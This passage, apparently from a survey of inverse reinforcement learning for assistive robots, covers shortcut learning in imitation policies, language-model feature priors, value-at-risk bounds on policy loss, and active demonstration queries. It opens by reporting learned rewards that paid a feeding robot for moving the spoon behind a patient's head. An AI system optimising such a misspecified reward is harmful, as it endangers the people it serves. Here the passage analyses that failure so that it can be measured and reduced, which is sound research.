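In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two match in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling once the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding them. Removing irrelevant features didn't fix this error because the signed difference was a relevant feature. In the reaching task, the robot learned to spin its arm because fast joint movement had correlated slightly with high reward, and removing the irrelevant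 features helped a lot.

The learned reward function predicted new comparisons accurately, but those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. Optimising the reward drove the robot into states that neither set contained, where this accuracy gave little assurance that the reward was right. This seriously limits how well a learned reward function can be checked by testing its predictions.

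Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. Recent evidence comes mainly from policies that copy actions without inferring a reward, but these policies face the same ambiguity about which features mattered. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot was trained to pull a book off a shelf horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, even if another book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials. Identifying the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%.

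Demonstrations can leave the objective open even when they come with a spoken or written instruction. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one of these models, π0, on two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the real robot succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and they no longer saw the robot choose its task by camera angle.

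Variety alone isn't enough. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, and another model's success in new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The viewpoint still identified the task, so the model could learn to choose the task without using the instruction.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with several models. With the largest difference in viewpoint, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of the swapped trials, and its successor π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never did, though it completed the right task only 10% of the time. All three had learned from the same demonstrations, which left two answers open, as in the two-route example. Each model's architecture and earlier training determined which one it learned.

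Gerigk and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut during training. They added a small network that predicts the task from the image features, and trained the image pathway to make those predictions fail. This keeps changing the visual signal, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide. For π0, wrong-task attempts fell to zero and success in swapped trials rose from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, the method failed in one training run out of three, and average success in familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%. It worked better on a real robot whose training had paired each task with a cup colour and a background. When that pairing changed, the method raised one SmolVLA variant's success rate from 0% to 100%. The method needs task labels and separate tuning for each model, and these tests covered only two tasks at a time.

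### Can background knowledge close the gap?

A person watching the bookshelf demonstrations would never suppose that the wall colour mattered, because they already know about books and gravity. Language models have much of this knowledge, so a natural approach is to let one supply what the demonstrations leave out. In the two-route example, if a model's input specified whether the red cells were carpet or an open stairwell, the model could provide a far better prior for r than a uniform one. It would be less help with facts specific to one person, such as those about a particular patient's back.

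*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which measurements matter. Its robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a person, a table and a laptop, and 19 numbers describe each state. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", which the language model uses to mark which of the 19 numbers are relevant. During training, the method adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises any resulting change in the reward function's output. When an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", the language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the demonstrator was avoiding.

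In simulation, a baseline that received the instruction without the relevance marks needed 4.7 times as much data on average to do as well. Hwang and colleagues then had two experts guide a real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations. The team used the learned rewards to choose among recorded test trajectories, and the average loss under the true reward was 45% lower than the baseline's. Without the language model's errors in marking relevance, it would have been 59% lower.

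When the language model misses a relevant number, training makes the reward function ignore something the person cares about. This is more dangerous than marking an irrelevant number, which only wastes data. Given a clear instruction, the model found every relevant number, though about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. With vague instructions, the clarification step recovered the right meaning 76% of the time. The model then marked fewer irrelevant numbers, but the share of relevant numbers it missed rose from 9% to 12%. Such misses are probably why a harsher version of the method, which sets unmarked numbers to zero, did poorly with the language model's marks.

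Masked IRL helps a robot learn from the objects it has seen, while *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses new ones. If a person demonstrates packing a paintbrush, a language model compares the demonstration with one the person wouldn't prefer and infers a likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model identifies which of them serve that intent. The robot then treats modelling clay like the paintbrush and applies its old reward function without retraining. Matching by appearance would have picked a dish scrubber, and matching by name would have picked a toothbrush.

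Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the reward favored the trajectory that the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and by 20% on two harder ones. It also made fewer mistakes on objects chosen to look or sound misleading, and it favored the right objects on a real robot arm. However, the researchers supplied written descriptions of the objects, which a working robot would have to produce from its cameras, and this could introduce errors.

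The language model also has to choose how broadly to describe the intent. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies", which includes clay, and "set aside painting supplies", which doesn't. The original ambiguity therefore remains, but it is now in the wording of the intent rather than in the weights. GIFT also labels anything irrelevant to the intent as a distractor, which would be a mistake for a hazard unrelated to art. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet calibrate its confidence or abstain when confidence is low. A robot using it could therefore leave the clay behind, or pack something it shouldn't, without any sign that the inferred intent was uncertain.

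## Putting a number on the risk

Some ambiguity about the reward will remain no matter how often the nurse demonstrates the lift, so the robot needs to calculate how much loss that ambiguity could cause. Brown and Niekum compare two calculations, both of which give an upper bound on any policy's loss. One assumes the worst possible reward function, and the other gives more weight to reward functions that fit the demonstrations.

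### The worst case

The value of a policy is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. If the nurse acts optimally, the robot's loss is therefore

$$\text{Loss}=w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_{\text{nurse}})-\mu(\pi)\big)=\sum_i w_i d_i$$

where dᵢ is the difference between the nurse's total of feature i and the robot's. The robot can estimate the differences from the demonstrations. It doesn't know the weights, only that their absolute values sum to 1.

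Think of that 1 as a budget. Each unit of weight on feature i adds at most |dᵢ| to the loss, so moving weight from a feature with a small difference to one with a larger difference raises the largest loss the budget can buy. The worst reward function puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest difference:

$$\text{Loss}\le\max_i|d_i|$$

This bound is slightly tighter than one Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, which used the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

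The bound is still loose, as the nurse's slow lift shows. That lift has 1 unit of bending and 5 of time. If the robot lifts even more slowly, with 0.5 units of bending and 9 of time, the differences are 0.5 and −4, so the bound is 4. The robot's loss is 4 if the reward function puts a weight of −1 on time and none on bending. But a nurse who cared only about time would have used the quick lift, which takes 3 units of time. Under the earlier bending-averse weights, which fit the slow lift, the robot's loss is only 0.625. The bound is loose because it uses the feature totals and ignores the alternatives the nurse turned down, which are most of the evidence about what the nurse wants.

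The calculation also needs complete demonstrations, an optimal demonstrator, and enough data to estimate the nurse's totals accurately. With only a few demonstrations, the result might not be an upper bound.

Any worst-case approach depends heavily on limiting the size of the rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example in which a demonstrator always takes the same one of three actions and the robot then has to act in a new environment. Without a limit on the rewards, every policy has an infinite worst-case loss in the new environment, because reward functions that fit the demonstrations can make its loss arbitrarily large. The robot therefore can't use worst-case loss to choose between policies.

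### The value-at-risk bound

Brown and Niekum's own method uses the reward posterior, so a reward function that contradicts the nurse's choices hardly affects the result. It has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute weights summing to 1. It does this by shifting small amounts of weight between pairs of features.
2. Calculate the policy loss under each reward function.
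3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss in the list, where

$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Step 2 adds little work because PolicyWalk has already found the best policy for each reward function it visits. The feature totals for the robot's own policy only have to be calculated once, and multiplying them by each set of weights gives the policy's value under those weights.

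The formula in step 4 guards against an unlucky sample. With 1,000 losses, the natural estimate of the 95% VaR is the 950th, but that will fall below the true VaR about half the time. Each sampled loss has a probability α of falling below the true VaR, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1−α)). The k-th loss is too low only if at least k of the samples fall below the true VaR, so the robot picks k large enough to make that unlikely. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5, which rounds up to 961.

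The formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal one, which introduces a small error. In a later derivation, Brown uses the exact probability that the j-th loss exceeds the VaR:

$$P(\text{VaR}_\alpha<\text{loss}_j)=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}$$

This gives the 961st loss a confidence of 94.0% and the 962nd a confidence of 95.7%. The approximation therefore stops one place too early, which hardly matters with 1,000 samples.

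With 30 samples it matters a lot. The formula gives k = 30, the largest loss in the list. That loss is too low whenever all 30 samples fall below the true VaR, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The real confidence is therefore 79%, although the robot would report 95%. Brown and Niekum give a limit on the approximation's error, but at N = 30 it allows an error of up to 64 percentage points, so it doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

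An exact calculation shows that 95% confidence requires at least 59 samples for α = 0.95, 299 for α = 0.99 and 2,995 for α = 0.999. A hospital that worries about very unlikely reward functions therefore needs thousands of samples.

The samples should also be independent, so most steps of the random walk must be discarded. In their grid-world tests, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth one, which left 495. That is more than enough for α = 0.95, but for α = 0.999, even using the largest of the 495 losses as the bound would give only 39% confidence.

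### The two-route example

The robot on the grid of white and red cells can now calculate the risk of its two routes, the shortcut through one red cell and the detour through ten white ones. Suppose the posterior contains five values of r, the penalty for a red cell when a white one costs 1:

| Penalty r | Probability | Loss of the shortcut | Loss of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 | 6 |
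| 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 30 | 0 |

The shortcut loses nothing with probability 0.80 and at most 2 with probability 0.95, so its 95% VaR is 2. The detour's is 6. A robot that minimises the 95% VaR takes the shortcut, despite a 5% chance of losing 30. If the last value of r were 4,000 instead of 40, the VaR would still be 2, because VaR marks where the worst 5% of cases begin and ignores how bad they are. (Conditional value at risk, which averages over those cases, would count the 30.)

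In practice, the sampling procedure would usually detect the large loss. Setting α = 0.95 ignores the worst 5% of losses, which is exactly the probability of r = 40, but the procedure uses a loss 11 places higher in the sorted list. With 1,000 samples, this is the 961st loss, and it would be 30 in about 94% of runs. But if r = 40 had a probability of 3%, the robot would report a loss of 2 or less about 95% of the time.

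The choice of units can also change which route has the higher VaR. The table measures losses in white cells, but the rule that absolute weights sum to 1 divides each loss by r + 1. The shortcut's loss of 30 becomes 30/41, or 0.73, and the detour's loss of 6 becomes 6/5, or 1.2. On this scale, the detour has the higher VaR even at α = 0.99, where its VaR in white cells is 6 and the shortcut's is 30. As with the dropped patients, the rule shrinks the loss most when one hazard outweighs everything else.

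### Tests in grid worlds and on a simulated highway

Brown and Niekum tested the method in 2017 on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds, each with eight kinds of terrain and random true weights. The robot moved in its intended direction 70% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. A simulated demonstrator that always acted optimally gave demonstrations of 100 steps each.

They compared their bounds with an earlier one by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire. All three bounds in the table apply to a policy that the robot learned by matching the demonstrator's feature totals:

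| Bound, at 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Worlds where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

By the older bound, the robot would need 23,146 demonstrations to get down to the 0.94 that the new method reached after one. (The formula and settings in the paper actually give about 102 in place of 142.59, and about 11,800 demonstrations, but the conclusion is the same.)

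The older bound is too loose to be useful at these sample sizes. The discount factor was 0.9, so no feature total could exceed 10, and by the budget argument no policy could lose more than 10. A bound of 142.59 is 14 times that maximum. Even by the printed figures, the older bound would fall below 10 only after about 200 demonstrations.

But the comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage. Syed and Schapire's bound limits how far an average over m demonstrations can stray from the true average, without the prior and exponential demonstrator model that the VaR bound requires. Much of the improvement comes from these extra assumptions, so it depends on how accurate they are.

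The bounds also have to be reliable for bad policies. Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy in each world and changed its action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 states. After one demonstration, most of the bounds became less reliable as the policy got worse, but the 99% VaR bound stayed reliable. After nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds were correct more than 95% of the time, even for policies that were wrong in over three quarters of the states.

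In the highway test, where the VaR bounds ranked three driving policies correctly after one demonstration, the worst-case bound did badly:

| Policy | Average collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound rated a car that tries to cause collisions as safer than one that avoids them. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, while the safe policy stayed mostly in the right lane, so their totals for that lane differed a lot. Collisions are brief, so even a car that seeks them out has a fairly small total for that feature. The worst-case bound depends only on the largest difference, so it penalised a harmless preference for the right lane more than crashing. The VaR bound avoided this because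 the demonstrator kept changing lanes but never hit anyone.

### What later work has added

The VaR bound depends on an accurate posterior, but for large tasks the robot can only approximate it. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested three approximation methods on 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each. They counted how often a 90% interval for a state's reward contained the true reward. It did so 89% of the time for a long random walk, 90% for their own neural network, and 52% for AVRIL, an older fast approximation. A robot that calculated its VaR from AVRIL's posterior would probably report far too little risk.

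Their network was less accurate in the tail of the posterior, which determines a VaR bound. Bajgar and colleagues used each posterior to choose a cautious policy, then scored the policies by their average return over the worst 10% of reward functions from the random walk. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward, the network's cautious policy scored 50 and the random walk's scored 62. So a method can pass the 90% interval test and still misjudge the rare reward functions under which a policy does badly.

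A policy can have a high estimated risk just because the robot has too little information to identify it as good. In the same experiment, the policy that was best under the true reward scored −4 on this measure. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the best policy freely crossed the others, where the robot's estimates allowed for large penalties.

Other recent work gives guarantees about learning from more demonstrations. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides the first such guarantee for a robot that chooses which demonstrations to request from an imperfect demonstrator. The aim is to reduce the probability of a policy loss of ε or more to at most δ. This δ corresponds to 1 − α in Brown and Niekum's notation, so the aim is essentially a VaR below ε.

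The proof uses the fact that, until the robot reaches its target, there is always some state where another demonstration would, on average, give it at least a fixed amount of information about whether its policy is making a serious mistake. The robot's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that amount gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations.

The theorem's limit on the number of requests is too high to help a hospital decide how much of a nurse's time to book. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives a limit of about 1.5 trillion. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, a variant of the method got the probability of losing 0.1 or more down to 10% within about 50 requests, each for a single action. The theorem is still useful for showing that the robot won't get stuck asking useless questions, as an earlier method did.

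Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss in environments where nobody has given a demonstration. In their setting, the demonstrator can do the task in several versions of an environment, such as a lab where engineers vary the friction or weight of the objects. After n rounds of m demonstrations each, the loss in a new environment P is, ignoring constants and logarithms, at most

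$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Its numerator depends on how many independent combinations of the weights the available versions can reveal, and on how noisy that information is. The second term doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. B limits the size of the weights, and g⊥(P) measures how strongly the best behaviour in P depends on combinations of weights that none of the available versions reveals. g⊥(P) is zero if those versions reveal everything that matters in P. Otherwise the engineers have to add a more informative version to reduce it.

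In small simulations, Villin and colleagues learned from 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from a single version and 0.03 when their method spread them over ten very different versions. With a less evenly varied set of ten, it was 0.24 for a single version and 0.14 for their method.

A robot can report the VaR as a number, but it can't yet do so for this bound. The formula leaves out constants, and the guarantee holds only after a warm-up period whose required length depends on the unknown reward. Villin and colleagues chose a warm-up of a third of the demonstrations in their experiments. The theorem also assumes that the robot knows how consistently the demonstrator acts. If that assumption is wrong, the bound needs another term for the error.

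### What the two probabilities cover

Suppose the lifting robot reports, with 95% confidence, that the 95% VaR of its policy loss is at most 0.2. The two 95% figures refer to different things.

The first, α, describes the robot's uncertainty about the nurse. Given the demonstrations, the prior and the demonstrator model, there is a 95% probability that the nurse's reward function gives the policy a loss no greater than the VaR. More lifts by the nurse can reduce this uncertainty.

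The second, 1 − δ, describes the accuracy of the sampling. With 95% confidence, the reported 0.2 is at least as high as the VaR the robot would calculate from the whole posterior. More computing time can push this confidence close to 100%, but it gives the robot no new information about the nurse.

If all the assumptions are right, the nurse's true reward function is like one more draw from the posterior, which gives a simple way to combine the two. With 1,000 independent samples, its loss is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps below, between and above the sorted losses. The bound is the 961st loss, which has 961 of those gaps below it, so the true loss is within the bound with a probability of 961/1,001, or 96%. By the same reasoning, a bound from 30 samples still holds 97% of the time on average, but these bounds vary so much from run to run that about a fifth of them are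 below the true VaR.

This calculation also helps to interpret the 98% success rate in the grid worlds. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that the robot used as its prior. The demonstrator was optimal, and the robot assumed a β of 100, which describes a nearly optimal demonstrator. Under these conditions a bound like this should hold about 96% of the time, so the result shows that the method calculates the bound as intended. Bajgar and colleagues also generated their demonstrations from the model that the robot assumed. Neither test involved a person. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator noisier but kept β high, the bounds often fell below the true loss.

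Neither probability accounts for a poor choice of prior. In the two-route example, the shortcut's 95% VaR is about 9 white cells under the earlier prior that spread r evenly between 0 and 20, and about 85 under the one that went up to 100. The demonstration, α and δ are the same both times. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior over the weights to avoid favouring any particular reward function, and they say the best prior for safety bounds is an open question.

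The probabilities don't cover mistakes in the features or the environment model either. The robot that has no feature for a patient's drip could sample a million reward functions, report a very small loss with almost complete confidence, and still pull out the tube. The demonstrator model can also be wrong, and Brown and Niekum suggest experiments with human subjects to find out which models match how people demonstrate.

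## Knowing when there are enough demonstrations, and what to ask for next

The robot can use a bound on policy loss to judge when the nurse has demonstrated enough lifts. It recalculates the bound after each lift and asks for another until the bound is low enough. It can also use the same calculation to work out which demonstration would help most.

### Demonstration sufficiency

Trinh and colleagues say that a robot has enough demonstrations D when its policy π satisfies

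$$P\big(\text{Loss}(\pi,R^*)\le\varepsilon\mid D\big)\ge\alpha$$

This is the same as requiring the VaR of the loss to be at most ε. Their robot uses the best policy for the most probable reward function, but the definition applies to any policy.

In the lifting example with β = 1, three slow lifts by the nurse are just enough for α = 0.95, and α = 0.99 requires five. In practice, the robot would usually ask for a fourth lift at α = 0.95. This is because with 1,000 sampled reward functions it uses the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, and after three lifts slow lifting would still be wrong under about 47 of the samples.

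Checking after every lift makes the robot slightly more likely to stop too early. If the robot's assumptions are right, the posterior is equally valid whenever it stops. But each check uses a new sample, which has a 5% chance of putting the bound below the true VaR, and the robot stops the first time the bound looks low enough, so more checks give it more chances to stop by mistake. Larger samples make the error in the bound too small to matter.

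### Two stopping rules

Trinh and colleagues' main rule applies this test to normalised loss, so ε is a percentage of what a random policy would lose. The other rule suits a hospital that already trusts some baseline policy, such as the factory lifting routine. It measures improvement over the baseline:

$$\text{Improvement}=\frac{V^{\pi}(R)-V^{\text{base}}(R)}{V^{\text{base}}(R)}$$

The robot calculates this for every sampled reward function and stops when a cautious lower estimate exceeds the improvement the user asked for.

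The formula gives the wrong sign when the baseline's value is negative. Replacing a quick lift worth −3 with a slow one worth −2 is an improvement, but the formula gives 1/(−3), or −33%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline corrects the sign, but tiny gains would still look enormous when the baseline is close to zero.

Stopping when new demonstrations no longer change the policy is a simpler rule, but it can fail badly because the policy also stops changing when demonstrations repeat the same information. A hundred identical walks in the two-route example would leave the policy unchanged and the shortcut as uncertain as before.

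### How well the rules work

Trinh and colleagues tested their loss rule in four simulated environments. Two of them, a grid with four kinds of terrain and a road with traffic, had a limited number of states. The other two were continuous, and their tasks were landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot smoothly past a pit of lava. The simulated demonstrator always acted optimally, from states chosen at random.

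They compared it with two rules adapted from ordinary machine learning. One stops when the policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The other sets aside one demonstration out of every few and stops when the policy reproduces all those set aside. They scored each rule by F1, which is 1 if the robot always stops when its true loss is below the threshold and never stops otherwise.

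In the grid and on the road, the loss rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. The unchanged-policy rule needed somewhat fewer demonstrations but stopped too early far more often. Checking against held-out demonstrations was about as accurate as the loss rule, but the loss rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. In the continuous environments, the loss rule needed fewer demonstrations than either of the others. The improvement rule scored between 0.95 and 1. Its score fell in the grid and on the road as users asked for more improvement, because the robot kept asking for demonstrations after it already had enough.

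F1 gives equal weight to stopping too early and carrying on too long. On a ward, an extra lift takes a minute of the nurse's time, but stopping too early could injure a patient, so a hospital should look at the rate of early stops separately.

Older theoretical bounds require far more demonstrations than the nurse could give. To guarantee a normalised loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations, and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. At one lift a minute, day and night, even the smaller number would take more than three years. If the threshold is relaxed to 0.5, the bounds still require 64,963 and 146,166 demonstrations.

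Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, who taught a simulated robot in the grid and on the road without knowing which stopping rule it was using. The loss rule had a threshold of 0.3. Afterwards they rated how well the final policy matched what they wanted, from 1 to 5:

| | Loss rule | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
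| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Road: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Road: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ratings, so it gives good evidence that the rule saves effort but weak evidence that people prefer the result. Participants made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% on the road.

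The loss rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated demonstrator. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative situations, while the simulation selected them at random. This may also explain why the unchanged-policy rule was slower here, since informative demonstrations change the policy more often.

A threshold of 0.3 is also very loose for a hospital, because it allows the robot to lose up to 30% of what it would lose by acting at random.

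### Asking where the risk is highest

People can't always tell what a robot still needs to see. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) therefore lets the robot choose what to ask for. Its method, ActiveVaR, calculates the value at risk (VaR) of the policy's loss for each possible starting state. The robot asks what to do in the state with the highest VaR, adds the answer to its demonstrations and repeats. It stops when even the worst state has a VaR below a threshold ε, which is stricter than requiring a low average over starting states.

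In the two-route grid, the robot doesn't ask for a demonstration from the original start because its possible loss there is close to zero. It does ask for one from the other start, because crossing the red cell from there has a 95% VaR of 2 under the earlier five-value posterior.

One demonstration from the new start teaches the robot more about r than a hundred from the old one. Suppose β is 1. If the demonstrator crosses the red cell, the probability that r is 40 falls from 5% to almost zero, and the VaR of crossing falls to 0. If the demonstrator goes around, the probability that r is 12 rises from 15% to 62%, and the probability that r is 40 rises from 5% to 24%. The robot should then go around too, and the VaR of doing so falls from 6 to 2.

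The robot can also use ActiveVaR to request a critique. It runs its current policy from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. The person only has to recognise good behaviour rather than demonstrate it. An earlier method that chose critiques by how much information they would give learned more from each one, but took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

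The most realistic test was setting a table. A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the middle, above a cup, or anywhere on the table. The robot generated 50 random arrangements of the objects, picked the one where its placement had the highest VaR, and asked where the vase should go. It did the same for a spoon that belonged in a bowl. Over 100 simulated trials of each task, this led to smaller placement errors than asking about random arrangements. The team then tried the learned preferences on a real robot.

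Choosing questions carefully saves more demonstrations when useful questions are rare. In ordinary random grids, where almost any state reveals something about the weights, ActiveVaR only modestly outperformed random questions. In a grid with a barrier, the robot needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations with random questions as with ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01. When Trinh and colleagues added risk-aware queries to their stopping rules in the grid and on the road, the robot needed about 13% fewer states. A nurse would probably save more demonstrations if most lifts were routine and a few awkward ones mattered.

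The riskiest situation may be one that nobody should set up with a real patient, so the nurse would need a simulator or a dummy to answer a question about it.

### Asking for information about mistakes

A high VaR shows where a bad outcome might start, but the mistake may come later. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two choices in a row. The first is minor, with options worth 2 and −2, and the second is major, with options worth 10 and −10. The robot doesn't know which option is better in either choice.

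With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can lose at most 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the minor choice onwards and 20 from the major choice, so ActiveVaR asks about the minor choice. If the robot is equally likely to start at either one, its expected loss is 10.5. A reliable answer about the minor choice reduces this to 9.5, while an answer about the major choice would reduce it to 1. The problem arises because the robot asks for only one action. If it asked for a whole demonstration starting at the minor choice, the demonstrator would go on to make the major choice too.

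The method that the paper proposes instead, PAC-EIG, looks for individual mistakes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means a loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. EIG stands for expected information gain. For each state and each action the robot could have taken instead, the method asks how much better the alternative would be if the robot acted optimally afterwards. It gives the robot's own choice one of three labels:

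- correct, if the alternative is no better;
- approximately correct, if it is better by less than ε(1 − γ);
- not correct, if it is better by at least that much.

The factor 1 − γ is there because small mistakes add up. If the robot loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step, its total discounted loss stays below ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, it can lose up to 0.01 per step.

The robot can't observe the true labels, but it can calculate what the labels would be under each reward function in its sample. It then asks for the demonstration that should, on average, provide the most information about the true labels.

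Comparing the robot's choice with each alternative separately matters. Suppose the robot can take an action worth 0, or choose between two others, one worth 50 and one worth −100, without knowing which is which. It sensibly takes the 0. Its loss is then certain to be 50, so a method that looks for uncertainty about the loss would see nothing to ask. PAC-EIG would ask, because it doesn't know which alternative is the better one. (ActiveVaR would also notice the problem, since a certain loss of 50 is a VaR of 50.)

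PAC-EIG guarantees, as described earlier, that the expected number of requests is finite. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a robot that knows how its actions affect the environment, and a demonstrator who follows the exponential model with a known β. It also uses the exact posterior, whereas a real robot has only a sample from it.

A plausible method can lack this guarantee and fail completely. With one earlier method, the robot asks for demonstrations that pass through states where the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict. In a test grid with a jail cell that nobody can leave, the robot asked about the jail every time. Actions make no difference there, so the demonstrator acts at random and stays unpredictable however often the robot asks. PAC-EIG found the best policy within 10 requests in all 16 runs.

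PAC-EIG's advantage over ActiveVaR was less clear. On an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the two did about equally well. On a 10 × 10 grid with only two possible starts, a variant of PAC-EIG did much better than ActiveVaR, but the plain version did not. The variant gives more weight to mistakes in states the robot is likely to visit, which seems to have made the difference. The paper calls ActiveVaR a strong option.

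With either method, the nurse has to wait. Choosing a question takes a fraction of a second, but updating the posterior took up to five minutes per request on the 10 × 10 grid with a single processor thread.

### Changing the environment

If two reward functions produce the same behaviour throughout an environment, demonstrations there cannot distinguish them, whatever the starting state. Villin and colleagues therefore let the robot choose which version of the environment to request a demonstration in.

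The robot first requests demonstrations in each available version in turn, because it doesn't yet know enough about the reward to tell which versions are informative. It then looks for a version where the best behaviour depends heavily on combinations of weights that the demonstrations so far have left uncertain, because its current reward could do the most harm there and a demonstration would be most useful.

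In small simulations, this approach needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that the comparison methods needed to learn a reward that transferred equally well. It makes sense when the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to collect. It therefore suits a lab that can put sandbags on a dummy better than a hospital ward, which can't change its patients.

### Telling the person what is unclear

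With all these methods, the robot chooses a situation to ask about, and the person has to work out why it is asking. Merker and colleagues have the robot name the feature it is unsure about. Their method is meant for cases like the neglected laptop in the coffee example.

A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then looks for neglected features by measuring how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations. If the person was controlling the cup's tilt, the tilt should be similar every time. To estimate how much variation to expect, the robot simulates many demonstrators who care about a feature and many who don't. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variation it observed.

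The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes that the person paid close attention to the named feature and less to the others. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after hearing which feature was unclear.

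Only the explanations improved the learned reward function, raising its score by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations lowered the score by an average of 0.018 when people had no guidance and 0.016 when they had watched the robot, after which they often misjudged which feature it had got wrong. But the explanations didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported. Five people preferred the explanations, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

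Most of the benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it assumed that people had attended equally to every feature in all of them, the explained demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about the same as the others. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. That weighting is justified only if the robot knows what the person was attending to, and the explanation gives it grounds to assume this.

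The study made things easier for the robot in two ways. The explanation always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered. The study therefore didn't test what happens when the robot asks about a feature the person doesn't care about. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters, which seems sensible because a yes-or-no question takes little effort to answer.

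### What each question can reveal

| What the robot asks for | What the answer can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
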